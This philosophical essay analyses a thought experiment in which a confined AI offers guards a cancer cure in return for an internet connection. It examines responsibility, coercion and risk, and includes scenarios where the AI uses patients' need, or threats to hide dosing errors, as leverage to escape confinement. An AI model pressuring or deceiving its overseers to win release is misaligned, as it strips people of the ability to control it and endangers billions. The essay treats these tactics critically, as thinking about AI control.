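Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money tomorrow. Pascal refuses. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and by his own figures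 the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands the wallet over.

Pascal loses because he names his probability first and the mugger names the reward afterwards. Pascal gave a better answer earlier in the conversation, when he said there might be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but a much smaller chance that he would bring 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, highlights this answer and notes that the mugger doesn't dispute it. If Pascal's belief in the promise shrinks at least as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger can't improve the offer by promising more.

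The guards in the cancer case have no doubt that the treatment works, so they can't dismiss it as Pascal could dismiss the magic. But the AI can't make the benefit larger just by naming a larger number, because a drug saves no more people than the disease would have killed before someone else found a cure. About 170,000 people die each day of all causes, or 62 million a year. Even a medicine that prevented every death for five years would save 310 million lives and raise the break-even point to only 3.8%. If the guards put the risk at 5% because of the demand, no medicine that others would find within five years could justify release, though one that nobody else would find for decades might.

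To go further, the AI has to promise what it will do once it is free, such as ending ageing or protecting humanity for the next million years. Under Bostrom's simple model, guards who count years of life and believe the promise of 1,400-year lives could accept a risk of nearly 97%. But they have evidence that the drug works and no comparable evidence about the AI's conduct after release, so they should discount these promises as steeply as Pascal discounted the 20,000 livres.

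Guards who count future people are also vulnerable to arguments based on tiny probabilities. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing that this everyday act has a tiny chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. A confined AI could similarly argue that only its freedom will prevent some later extinction. Guards make a similar mistake if they refuse a real cure because of a one in 3 quadrillion chance of losing 10²³ lives. But they don't need such numbers to justify refusing when the risk is a few per cent and the lives at stake are those of people already living.

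Pascal could also try to protect himself by deciding in advance how to answer such people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, argues that this works against a mugger who threatens to torture people, because Pascal can commit to ignoring all threats and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. It works less well against Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward and so appears to offer such a trade.

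*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities, the probability-weighted values that guide his choices. Guards have at least as much reason to do so, since a very capable AI is arguing with them while they make their estimate. Suppose a guard puts the added risk at 0.1%, low enough to comply, but admits a one in 20 chance that the AI has misled him and the true figure is 10%. His overall estimate should then be about 0.6%, which is too high to comply.

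## Who is responsible for the deaths after a refusal

A guard who turns down the treatment because releasing the AI is too dangerous may have judged the risk correctly, but people he could have helped will still die. Their families may say he killed them. Whether they are right depends partly on what he did, because "refusing a cure" can describe at least four acts.

A guard might never ask the AI medical questions, and so never find out whether it knows how to treat a cancer. He might reject the AI's terms, such as a demand for an internet connection in exchange for the treatment. He might destroy or suppress a treatment the AI has already provided, for example by deleting the only copy of its explanation. Or he might stop a colleague who has the explanation and is about to send it to a hospital.

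Most people would think much worse of the guard who deletes the file than of the guard who never asked, even though the same patients could die in either case.

### Killing, letting die and preventing a rescue

Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) gave an influential account of why it can matter how someone comes to die. It separated negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them. On this account, doctors may refuse a scarce drug to a patient who needs the whole supply in order to save five others who each need a fifth of it, but they may not kill a man to make a serum from his body, even if the serum would save just as many people.

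Foot later described the difference between killing and letting die in terms of sequences of events, in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). Someone who starts a fatal sequence, or keeps one going, is the agent of the death. Someone who did not start the sequence but lets it run on only allows the death. In her example, rescuers are driving to save five people from a rising tide. They may drive past a sixth person who is in some other danger, but if he is trapped on the road, they may not run him over. One person dies and five live in both versions. Foot explained the difference by people's rights, because it usually takes more to justify interfering with someone than withholding help.

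In the cancer case, the patients die of a disease that the guards did not start. A guard who never asks for a treatment, or refuses to give the AI something in return for one, lets patients die but does not kill them. He may still be to blame. Foot accepted that a man can murder his child by starving it as well as by poisoning it. But a good reason, such as protecting other people, can sometimes justify letting someone die when it would not justify killing them.

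Deleting a treatment is harder to classify as either killing or letting die. The guard acts, and patients die who would otherwise have lived, but they die of cancer. Foot counted removing an obstacle, such as pulling out a plug so that water flows, as another way of allowing something to happen. On that view, the guard who deletes the file only lets patients die, which seems too lenient.

Jeff McMahan discussed such cases in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2012) describes his main example, in which a firefighter puts up a net and somebody jumps towards it from a burning building. If an enemy of the jumper takes the net away, the enemy harms the jumper. If the firefighter moves the net to another building to catch two other people, he only lets the jumper die. McMahan concluded that removing a protection counts as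 letting die if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs his continued help or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, removing it is doing harm.

A treatment in a file is not yet protecting anyone, so what matters is who provided it. A confined AI can reach patients only through its guards. If it gives them the treatment freely and a guard deletes it, he resembles a courier who burns a parcel of medicine, and on McMahan's account he has harmed the patients. If his own project worked for years to obtain the treatment, he has a better case that he only failed to help them, because he is closer to a firefighter who moves his own net.

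Woollard imagines a man taking away a net that would have caught a jumper. She thinks he may do this to save his wife if the net is his own, but not if it belongs to the jumper. She adds that many people would call it murder if he took back his own net only to save its expensive frame from the heat. So even a guard with every right to the treatment would need a serious reason for deleting it.

Woollard notes that other philosophers think these cases need a category of their own. One of them, Matthew Hanser, argued in 1999 that preventing a rescue harms the victim and infringes a negative right, as killing does. But he held that it is in itself no worse than letting the victim die. If a rock would have stopped a runaway car short of a cliff, someone who moves the rock harms the driver but does not push the car over. Hanser counted an act as preventing a rescue only if the rescue was already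 on its way.

The three accounts would classify the guard's four possible acts as follows, on the usual reading of Foot.

| What the guard does | Foot | McMahan | Hanser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks for a cure | Lets patients die | Lets patients die | Lets patients die |
| Declines to pay for one | Lets patients die | Lets patients die | Lets patients die |
| Destroys one already in hand | Lets patients die, by removing an obstacle | Does them harm, unless the guards provided the cure | Prevents a rescue |
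| Stops a colleague from passing it on | Lets patients die, by removing an obstacle | Does them harm | Prevents a rescue |

Stopping the colleague is usually the most serious of the four, because someone other than the guard is already carrying out the rescue. Hanser also pointed out that a person who blocks a rescuer stands in a morally significant relation to both the person who dies and the person whose good deed he prevents. Deleting the file may wrong no colleague, but it can do more damage. A colleague who is stopped can try again tomorrow, but if the guard destroyed the only copy, patients may wait decades for someone to rediscover the treatment.

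A guard who does either of these things also lacks the best reason for refusing, which is to keep the AI confined. Withholding a genuine treatment from patients does nothing to confine it. If he suspects the treatment is a lure, he has a reason to hold it back while someone checks it, but hardly a reason to destroy it.

Never asking the AI for cures is usually the least serious case, because the guard doesn't know there is anything to ask for. But a project that never asks may miss dozens of cures, and ignorance doesn't excuse its guards if they avoided asking so that they wouldn't know.

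Suppose instead that the colleague has no treatment yet and is about to open the connection to get it. A guard who stops him also keeps the treatment from patients, and may even be preventing a rescue in Hanser's sense. But the colleague has no right to expose everyone else to the danger, and the guard is protecting them, like someone who stops the rescuer at the pond from opening the sluice.

### Blaming the AI

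The guard who refused the AI's demand may also argue in his defence that the AI, not he, is responsible for the deaths. It could type out the treatment today and lose almost nothing by doing so, but it lets patients die because it wants a network connection.

Guards who refuse in other ways can't defend themselves by saying that the AI withheld the treatment. When a guard deletes the treatment or stops a colleague from sending it, the AI has already handed it over. An AI that can only answer questions may have had no chance to offer the treatment if nobody asked. The defence also fails against a bare plea, because the AI is not withholding anything.

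#### Jim and the captain

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, so it does not matter to them whether an outcome comes about through somebody else's decision. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) called the result negative responsibility, the idea that we are just as responsible for what we allow or fail to prevent as for what we bring about ourselves.

In Bernard Williams's example, a traveller named Jim wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. As a courtesy to a foreign guest, the captain invites Jim to shoot one of them, and promises to free the other nineteen if he does. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

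Williams did not think Jim could say that it was none of his business. If he refuses, the relatives can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. But Williams denied that a refusal would make Pedro shoot, and he thought the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. Jim's refusal only leaves Pedro and the captain an opportunity to carry out their own aims. Similarly, if the AI tells the guard that his refusal forces it to let patients die, that is false, because it can still give them the treatment.

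Williams nevertheless supposed that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. He objected mainly to the idea that the answer was obvious and that Jim could find it just by adding up the deaths.

That concession doesn't apply to the guards. *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency* (McMahan, 2010) lists some features that the philosopher Frances Kamm thought might help to justify Jim. The deal is in every villager's interest before anyone knows whom he will shoot, and the one he does shoot would have died anyway and would have agreed to it. Most of the people a released AI might kill do not have this cancer, would otherwise live, and have not begged anyone to take the risk.

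A guard may also hear that a less careful colleague will accept the deal if he doesn't. His situation is then closer to that of George, the other character in Williams's discussion. George is an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A friend can get him a job developing them, and says a keener man will take it if George refuses. Utilitarians would tell George to accept, but Williams thought they would be wrong.

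#### Abrams and the terrorists

Alan Gewirth went further than Williams and argued that another person's choice can remove our responsibility altogether. In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (Gewirth, 1981), he imagines terrorists who threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, and that he is not responsible for the deaths if the terrorists carry out their threat.

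He first rejected two easier defences: that Abrams doesn't intend the deaths in the city, and that he would only be letting people die. We hold a manufacturer responsible for deaths caused by carcinogenic additives he puts in food for profit, even though he doesn't intend them. We also hold someone responsible for letting a man drown by failing to throw him a rope.

Gewirth relied instead on what he called the principle of the intervening action. Suppose what one person does, or fails to do, leads to a harm only because a second person then acts. If the second person knows the circumstances and causes the harm intentionally or recklessly, the first is not morally responsible for it. Gewirth used the principle to defend Martin Luther King against critics who blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed his demonstrations. Gewirth held King's opponents responsible for them.

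Abrams must still do what he can for the city. Gewirth wanted him and the authorities to talk to the terrorists, publicise their grievances and search for the bomb. *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of class notes from Pomona College, interprets Gewirth's view as being that Abrams should refuse even if it turns out that his mother and the city cannot both be saved.

The principle seems to fit the guard's case, but unlike the terrorists, who would blow up the city, the AI did not cause the danger, since it gave nobody cancer. It lets people die by staying silent, just as the guard does by refusing, and neither one's failure to help excuses the other's, as with Singer's bystanders at the pond. The guard can reply that the AI behaves much worse than he does, since it could save the patients without asking for anything in return and is using their danger to get what it wants. Foot thought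 that if we let a beggar starve because we needed his body for research, we would violate a negative duty, not just fail to help him. The AI's silence is similar, though the AI needs the patients only to be in danger, not to die.

The principle is harder to defend when the demand is small. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, concluded that it would give the wrong result if Abrams refused a much less important demand. Suppose the AI wanted only a game of chess in return for the treatment. A guard who refused to play could not excuse himself by saying that the AI was free to hand over the treatment anyway. Gewirth himself thought that if someone threatens to kill hostages unless we break a promise to do something fairly unimportant, we should obviously break it. Pomona College's notes point out that the principle does not mention rights, so it would put all the responsibility on the terrorists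 even if Abrams could meet their demand without violating anyone's rights.

An intervening choice by the AI may reduce the guards' responsibility for deaths, but they can't consistently claim that it removes all of it. The principle that excuses them for refusing to open the connection would also excuse them for opening it, even if the AI then killed millions of people, because the AI's choice would again stand between what they did and the deaths. Yet the guards are there to prevent harm that the AI might choose to do, so they would bear some responsibility for those deaths, as a jailer would if he unlocked a murderer's cell and the murderer killed again.

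### Consequentialist replies

Some philosophers, including James Rachels in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), have argued that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. In an earlier example of his, which Foot discusses, one person pushes a child's head under the bathwater and another finds a child drowning in a bath and leaves it there. Rachels thought the two equally bad and concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die could not matter in itself. Foot agreed that they were equally bad, because we have a strong duty to save the child. But she said we do not always have such a duty, as the case of the rescuers hurrying to the five people shows.

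McMahan, who had done much to refine the distinction between killing and letting die, was uneasy about it too. His 1993 article ends with someone who must either kill one person or allow two to die. He found it hard to believe that how this person acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of the extra life lost if two people die instead of one.

A consequentialist guard can justify refusing without the distinction. By his own standard, he is responsible for the patients' deaths if he refuses and for the deaths in a catastrophe if he complies. If he expects more deaths from complying than from refusing, he should refuse and admit that the patients will die as a result of his choice.

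Consequentialists sometimes accuse people like Jim of self-indulgent squeamishness for letting others die to avoid killing anyone themselves. Williams replied that this accusation invites Jim to see his feelings as a utilitarian would, but doesn't show that they are mistaken. A guard who refuses to release the AI because he fears for billions of people is not being squeamish. The accusation is fairer if he thinks the risk is tiny but can't bear to be the one who releases the AI.

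Foot described a worry about ignoring whose choice leads to the harm. If a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless we torture one, and only the number of victims matters, we have a duty to torture the one. Anyone could then make us do wrong by threatening to do something worse, which is how moral blackmail works. A consequentialist can answer that giving in encourages more threats, and that this harm should be counted too. But this answer has little force if nobody else will ever hear of the episode.

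McMahan's later article makes a different objection that does not depend on consequentialism. Kamm had argued that the captain's offer transfers all responsibility for the killing from Jim to the captain, and that this makes it "more permissible" for Jim to shoot than if he had acted on his own initiative. McMahan answered that who will be responsible for an act is not a reason for or against doing it. In his example, Jim doesn't know what threatens the villagers. If Jim may shoot one to save the rest from a natural disaster, he may also do it to save them from the captain, since nobody thinks that natural harms are more important to prevent than equal harms caused by wrongdoing.

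McMahan also mentions Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which some people were reluctant to do what they believed would seriously harm others, but went ahead when the experimenters told them they would not be responsible. McMahan suspects an element of bad faith in such cases. A guard could deceive himself in the same way. He might refuse too readily because the AI will be blamed, or comply too readily because his manager has promised to take the blame.

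### If the AI is only a mechanism

So far the defence has assumed that the AI can be responsible for what it does. But it may not be a moral agent, meaning a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them. Gewirth's principle applies only if a person intervenes between the refusal and the deaths. He used "persons" broadly, for anything that might act for a purpose, so an AI that bargains for its freedom might qualify. But he also connected respect for persons with their ability to reflect on their purposes and control their behaviour accordingly. An AI could be very skilled at pursuing an internet connection and still lack that ability. A dog that keeps people away from a box of medicine has a purpose too, but we don't hold it responsible if a patient dies without the medicine.

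The AI may have no purposes, and may produce the words of a bargain only because its training made them likely. In that case, it is like a vault that holds a treatment and opens only when someone connects it to the internet. If the guard refuses to connect it, no one else who can be blamed makes a choice between his refusal and the patients' deaths, so some of the responsibility he had assigned to the AI may fall on him.

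This doesn't make his refusal wrong. A system with no understanding of morality can still do enormous harm with an internet connection, and McMahan's test suggests that the guard should give that danger the same weight whether he faces an agent or a lock. If the danger justified refusing the AI when he thought it was a villain, it still justifies refusing if he learns that the AI has no sense of right and wrong. But he may need to estimate the risk again, because the AI's apparent bad intentions may have been part of his evidence that releasing it was dangerous.

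Some responsibility may pass to the people who built the AI. They did not cause the cancer, and without their work there might be no treatment to withhold, so it would be odd to blame them for every death. Whether they made the patients worse off depends on what we compare the patients' situation with. But if the builders knew that their training methods could produce a system that held back cures, and could easily have fixed this, they would share the blame for the loss. They could not shift all of it to the guards, who made the final decision, because the builders helped create the choice the guards faced.

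There may also be nobody to blame. The makers may have taken every reasonable precaution and the guards may have refused for good reasons, while the AI is not the sort of thing that can be responsible. Writers on the ethics of technology call this a responsibility gap. People already accept that nobody is to blame for many deaths from cancer, although such a gap may seem intolerable after millions of deaths.

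Guards may never find out whether their AI is a moral agent, so they would be unwise to let their decision depend on the answer. If the AI is a moral agent, a guard who refused its terms can truthfully say that he did not kill the patients or make the AI withhold their treatment, and that the AI deserves most of the blame. But he still has to show that getting the treatment would have required giving up too much, just as he would if it were locked in a vault.

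A guard who refuses a treatment under orders might escape blame, but if the refusal was wrong, his orders would not make it right. McMahan discusses a similar case, in which a lawyer evicts a poor tenant on a landlord's instructions. Kamm thought the lawyer might be acting permissibly, with the responsibility passing to the landlord. McMahan thinks that if evicting the tenant is wrong, the lawyer acts wrongly too, though the demands of his profession may excuse him.

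## Whether a conditional cure is a threat or an offer

When the AI says it will explain its cancer treatment only in return for an internet connection, a guard may feel threatened. The AI could reply that it is only proposing a trade, as the seller of anything valuable may do. The patients' prospects are the same whether we call this a threat or an offer, but philosophers draw very different conclusions from the two.

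According to Garnett's *Coercion* (2018), when one person coerces another, normally with a threat, people usually infer that the coercer acted wrongly unless he had a strong justification. They also infer that it is unfair to hold the victim fully responsible for what he then did, or to hold him to a promise he made under coercion. Ordinary offers have none of these effects. A customer who is offered a holiday can turn it down without giving a reason, and if she buys it she has to pay.

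If the AI is threatening the guards, it wrongs them, any duty they had to comply seems weaker, and a promise to open the connection may not bind them. If it is making an offer, they are apparently free to accept or decline, but they should keep their word if they accept.

### Nozick's test and the rival baselines

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) still frames the debate. Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Worse and better are relative to a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. He also thought that a threat coerces only a person who gives in to it, so on his view the AI cannot coerce a guard who refuses.

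Every conditional proposal sets out what will happen if the recipient agrees and what will happen if she refuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company. To tell whether a proposal is a threat or an offer, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. A robber is threatening a passer-by, because she will be hurt if she keeps her purse, whereas normally she could keep it and be safe. A travel agent is only making an offer, because a customer who doesn't pay for a holiday gets no holiday, which is how things stood before.

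In the cancer case, patients go without the treatment if the guards refuse. The AI makes its proposal to the guards, but the patients bear the consequences. To tell whether the proposal is a threat or an offer, we have to compare what happens to the patients after a refusal with what would happen to them on the baseline.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". One of his examples is a drowning man whose rescuer demands something for saving him. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, explains that the rescuer is making a threat if people where he lives normally save the drowning, and an offer if they normally don't. It seems odd that living among callous people could improve a rescuer's moral position.

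Nozick saw that "expected" could also mean what morality leads us to expect. In his best-known case, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that the owner not beat the slave at all. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

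The preferred baseline can also be what usually happens, rather than what morality requires. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, describes Nozick's example of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now wants the addict to do an unpleasant task as well. Morality presumably requires the supplier to supply no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the new terms are a threat.

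Cancer patients prefer any course of events in which they get the treatment, so when the baselines differ, under Nozick's rule, the one that includes the treatment applies. The AI is therefore making an offer only if nobody expected it to provide the treatment and it had no duty to do so.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion is the standard work, relied on the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, and it coerces him only if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in. A threatened beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but perhaps not to commit a murder. If releasing the AI is as dangerous as the guards fear, refusing is a reasonable choice. Guards who complied could not then use coercion as an excuse, even if the AI had threatened them.

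Harry Frankfurt thought the expected course of events was too unstable to be the baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, yet he is only making a poorer offer. According to a second handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. In his view, the proposal is a threat if it leaves the recipient worse off than that.

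Under subtraction alone, almost every refusal to help would count as an offer, so Frankfurt added an exception. Withholding a benefit is a threat if the recipient cannot readily get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid serious harm, and faces an unfair or improper demand in return. Cancer patients clearly meet the first two conditions. But the handout's example of an improper demand is requiring a wrongful act in exchange for a life-saving drug. To judge whether the AI's demand is improper, the guards must therefore already know whether opening the connection would be wrong, which is what they hoped to decide by classifying the proposal as a threat or an offer.

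### Five versions of the cancer case

Suppose first that the AI has never worked on cancer, and its treatment surprises everyone. Without the AI's proposal, patients would have gone on as before, so it is making an offer on both the expected baseline and Frankfurt's subtraction. On the moral baseline, the answer depends on whether the AI ought to hand over the treatment anyway. It could do so by typing a few pages, so if it can have duties at all, Singer's principle seems to require it to. But people are allowed to charge for medicine. Garnett describes a private pharmacist who does nothing wrong by charging $50 to make up an urgently needed medicine, a reasonable price that the customer can easily afford. The comparison doesn't help the AI much, because the AI has no expenses to recover and what it asks for in return may be a disaster for people who never needed the medicine.

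Suppose the AI has answered medical questions freely for ten years and now stops, saying it will explain its latest treatment only in exchange for a connection. Zimmerman takes a similar case from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to cut off the money unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and is asking for something just, yet Zimmerman thinks he is making a coercive threat. The handout on Nozick gives a contrary example, in which a shop raises the price of bread after keeping it the same for a year. The shop has made a bad offer, perhaps an unfair one, but surely not a threat. Zimmerman answers that a buyer who can get a better price elsewhere faces only an unattractive proposal. Patients cannot get the treatment elsewhere, so the AI is more like the donor than the shop.

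Frankfurt's subtraction gives a different result here. Without the AI, patients would have had none of its earlier treatments either, so its silence leaves them no worse off than if it had never existed. But if hospitals and universities closed their own laboratories because they relied on the AI, patients may have less chance of a cure than they would have had without it, and its refusal to answer becomes a threat.

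In the third version, a public health project built the AI and runs it to produce cures. Garnett contrasts the private pharmacist with a corrupt, publicly paid one who must dispense the medicine for free but demands $50 for himself. The customer pays the same amount in both cases, but only the corrupt pharmacist withholds something he has a duty to give. White (2017) gives a parallel example in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*. A private investigator may refuse to look for your stolen jewels unless you pay him $1,000, but a police detective may not.

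Unlike the detective, an AI built to find cures never accepted its role or the duties that come with it. Its builders' intentions do not by themselves give it obligations, just as parents who raise a child to be a doctor do not thereby oblige her to practise medicine. If the AI owes the patients nothing, they may still have a claim against the project, which took public money to provide cures. That claim would give the project a reason to look for the treatment by other means, but not to give a dangerous system whatever it asked for.

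In the fourth version, the AI is a person whom the guards have wrongly confined, and it is bargaining for its freedom. This case needs more discussion, which follows.

Finally, suppose hospitals already use the AI's advice on doses, and the AI says it will hide dangerous errors in that advice unless the guards open the connection. Patients expect correct doses, ought to get them, and would not be poisoned if the AI had never existed, so this is a threat on all three baselines. If the AI also promises the cancer treatment in return for the connection, this becomes what some philosophers call a "throffer", which would leave people better off than normal if they comply and worse off if they refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes throffers as threats because refusing one leaves people below the baseline.

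The guards may be able to escape the AI's demand easily, however. Frankfurt imagined a robber's victim whose magic boots can carry him away at once. The robber does not have this man in his power, so the robber's demand is at most an ineffective threat. Guards who can stop hospitals from using the AI's advice are in much the same position, except that the hospitals lose whatever good the advice was doing.

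| Version | Expected course of events | Morally required course | Frankfurt's subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new cure nobody expected | Offer | Threat if the AI has a duty to rescue; otherwise an offer | Offer |
| An AI that has always answered and now stops | Threat | Threat if the AI has a duty to rescue; otherwise an offer | Offer, unless relying on the AI has left patients worse off |
| An AI built and run to produce cures | Threat | Threat if the AI itself owes patients its work; otherwise an offer | Offer, unless the project displaced other research |
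| A person wrongly confined | Offer, if the cure is new | Disputed: it may owe the patients a cure, but the guards owe it freedom | Offer |
| An AI that says it will cause new harm | Threat | Threat | Threat |

The last column leaves out Frankfurt's exception. Under that exception, the first three versions are all threats if an internet connection is an improper price. In the fourth, the AI asks only for what the guards owe it, and that price is hard to call improper.

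Under the expected baseline, the first two versions differ for a reason that seems irrelevant to the patients. A conditional cure is an offer if the AI has never helped anyone, but a threat if it has given away treatments for ten years. Expectations can also change. If the AI demanded something for every treatment, people would come to expect this, and each new demand would be an offer, just as the slave owner's proposal looks like an offer because he beats the slave every day.

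The moral baseline avoids this problem, but only because we decide what the AI owes the patients before we apply it. Zimmerman objects to moral definitions of coercion for this reason. In a dispute over whether employers coerce their workers, he says, the answer would depend entirely on who had which rights, and once we had settled that, few people would care whether we called it coercion.

### If the AI is a person

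Schwitzgebel (2023), in *We Shouldn't "Box" Superintelligent AIs*, compares a confined AI with the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, whom television producers have raised from birth on a set he takes for the real world. He argues that if an AI has whatever gives human beings their full moral status, people who confine it are imprisoning an innocent person. He expects theorists to disagree about which AIs qualify, and some to reasonably think a superintelligent AI has no more moral importance than a toaster, so its keepers will not know whether they are violating someone's rights or testing a machine.

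Suppose kidnappers are holding a doctor in a cellar, and she says that once they unlock the door, she will explain how to treat an epidemic in the town above. Few people would accuse her of threatening the town, since the kidnappers can get the treatment by doing what they should do anyway. If they told her instead that she could leave once she had explained the treatment, they would be acting like Nozick's slave owner, who wants something in return for stopping what he has no right to do. By the same reasoning, guards who promise a wrongly confined AI its freedom in exchange for cures are threatening it.

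But the townspeople did not kidnap the doctor, and she may owe them help whatever her captors do. An easy rescue requires almost no sacrifice, whereas explaining the treatment before she is freed may lose the doctor her only chance of getting out. That sacrifice is serious enough to excuse her from saving one stranger's finger. It is much less clear that it excuses her from saving millions of lives, since on Singer's stronger principle one person's freedom is not of comparable importance. If that is right, a wrongly confined AI should hand over the treatment and the guards should free it, and neither duty depends on the other side acting first.

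An AI's moral status therefore affects its bargaining position. If it is only a machine, it has no right to freedom, but it doesn't wrong the patients by keeping silent. If it is a person, it can demand freedom as a right, but it can hardly deny having duties to people it could save. By arguing that it is a person, an AI therefore weakens its case for withholding treatment from dying patients. Perhaps an AI could also suffer in confinement, as an animal can, without understanding any duty. The guards would then owe it decent treatment, and it would owe the patients nothing.

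Schwitzgebel accepts that it can be right to confine innocent people, as in a pandemic quarantine. He would allow this for AIs only where the risk is very large, and only if government agencies did it under the supervision of independent courts that recognised the AI's possible rights. He thinks people who cannot accept the risks of treating such an AI properly should not create it. One of his readers replied that parents often confine children who are not yet ready for the world, and that guards could treat a new AI the same way. But parents let their children out when they grow up, so guards who rely on this comparison need some idea of when an AI would count as ready.

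If the danger justifies confinement, the AI is like a traveller in quarantine who will not explain a cure until the doctors let him leave. The doctors owe him reasonable living conditions and a fair hearing about how long he must stay, even if he refuses to share what he knows, but they do not owe him release while he is infectious.

### Offers that coerce and offers that exploit

Most philosophers have held that only threats coerce. Zimmerman accepts that the slave owner is making an offer, since the slave would rather do the task than take the usual beating, but he calls the offer coercive. He counts an offer as coercive if the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a situation he would much prefer. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island beach, and the next day offers him a terrible job as the alternative to starving. In a second version,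 another factory owner on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, finds the man first and offers him a job just as bad. Zimmerman holds that both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

In another of Zimmerman's examples, which is close to the cancer case, someone quietly buys up all the penicillin and then sells it to an infected man at an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that this seller coerces his customer. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin, a seller who charged the same price would only exploit him. An AI that happens to find a treatment before anyone else is like the second seller. It would be like the first seller if it had kept others from finding the treatment, for example by giving a university misleading answers about the right molecule. Guards who receive such an offer would therefore have reason to check what the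 AI has been telling other researchers.

Garnett thinks the two sides in this debate are often talking about different things. Coercion can be a wrong that violates someone's rights, or it can be something bad in a person's life, that of being subject to someone else's will. In one of his cases, a very poor man sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price, because he sees no other way to get money. The buyer may violate none of his rights, and the man may be better off overall. But he has had to give up his own purposes for the buyer's, and Garnett counts that as a harm even if the deal was worth making.

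A person is coerced in this way when three conditions hold: he acts because he believes it is his only way to avoid something very bad, someone else has deliberately created that situation or made him believe in it, and that other person has motives he does not share. A guard who opens the connection because he cannot bear to let the patients die meets the first two conditions. Whether he meets the third depends on what the AI wants. If I give you a painkiller only to relieve your pain, you take it for the same reason I gave it, so I am not subjecting you to a purpose you don't share. Similarly, an AI that wanted the connection solely to treat patients would share the guard's motive, but one that wanted freedom for its own purposes would be coercing him, even if it had made him a genuine offer.

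Garnett follows the common view that to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of him, which is different from leaving him little choice. A poor man who is paid a million dollars for his kidney has as little choice as one who is paid less, but it is much harder to say that the buyer exploited him. An AI can exploit patients' need for a cure without threatening anyone or having caused their illness.

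Lyons suggested recognising a hard bargain of this sort by whether one side gets far more than the least it would have accepted while the other gets hardly more than its own minimum. The AI loses almost nothing by explaining the treatment, so if it has no other reason to keep silent, its minimum is close to zero. Suppose the treatment saves 30 million lives and the guards think that release adds a 0.36% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. They should then expect about 29.5 million deaths from accepting, so humanity gains roughly half a million lives on average, and the AI gets its freedom. A deal like this can pass the break-even test and still be grossly unfair, especially since most of the people exposed to the danger do not have cancer.

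### The proposer's power and responsibility

In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), the philosopher Scott Anderson argues that theorists since Nozick have focused on the target of coercion when they should focus on the coercer. They define coercion by how the target's situation changes, so they need a baseline to measure the change against. Anderson imagines owning a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty* and asking an exorbitant price from someone who longs to have it. Nozick's conditions on what the coercer must say and intend fit this seller about as well as they fit a gunman. They would even fit a child who sincerely threatened to use a water pistol. Anderson thinks the gunman is different because he has the power to hurt people and so to enforce his demands.

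By this standard, an AI that can only answer questions is closer to the bookseller. It can withhold something, but it cannot physically harm or detain the guards. The guards can do a good deal to the AI, and Anderson also counts direct force as coercion, so the clearest coercion in the cancer case is the confinement itself, whether or not it is justified. The positions could reverse once the AI had its connection and could act on computers around the world.

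Joan McGregor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises her view, thinks that a strong party coerces a weak one by taking advantage of the weak party's dependence on it and its own power to influence whether some great evil befalls them. Patients who can get the treatment only from the AI depend on it in this way, so on her view the AI could coerce them by attaching conditions to the cure. If the AI is a person, the guards might also be able to coerce it, because it depends on them for its freedom.

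White sets aside the distinction between threats and offers and asks what is wrong with putting someone under this kind of pressure. He argues that a coercer makes the target responsible for ensuring that the coercer behaves as he should. A mugger who says he will shoot you unless you hand over your wallet makes it your job to keep him from committing murder, though that was always his own responsibility. The same is true if he points the gun at a stranger, which is closer to the guards' situation because the lives at stake are not theirs.

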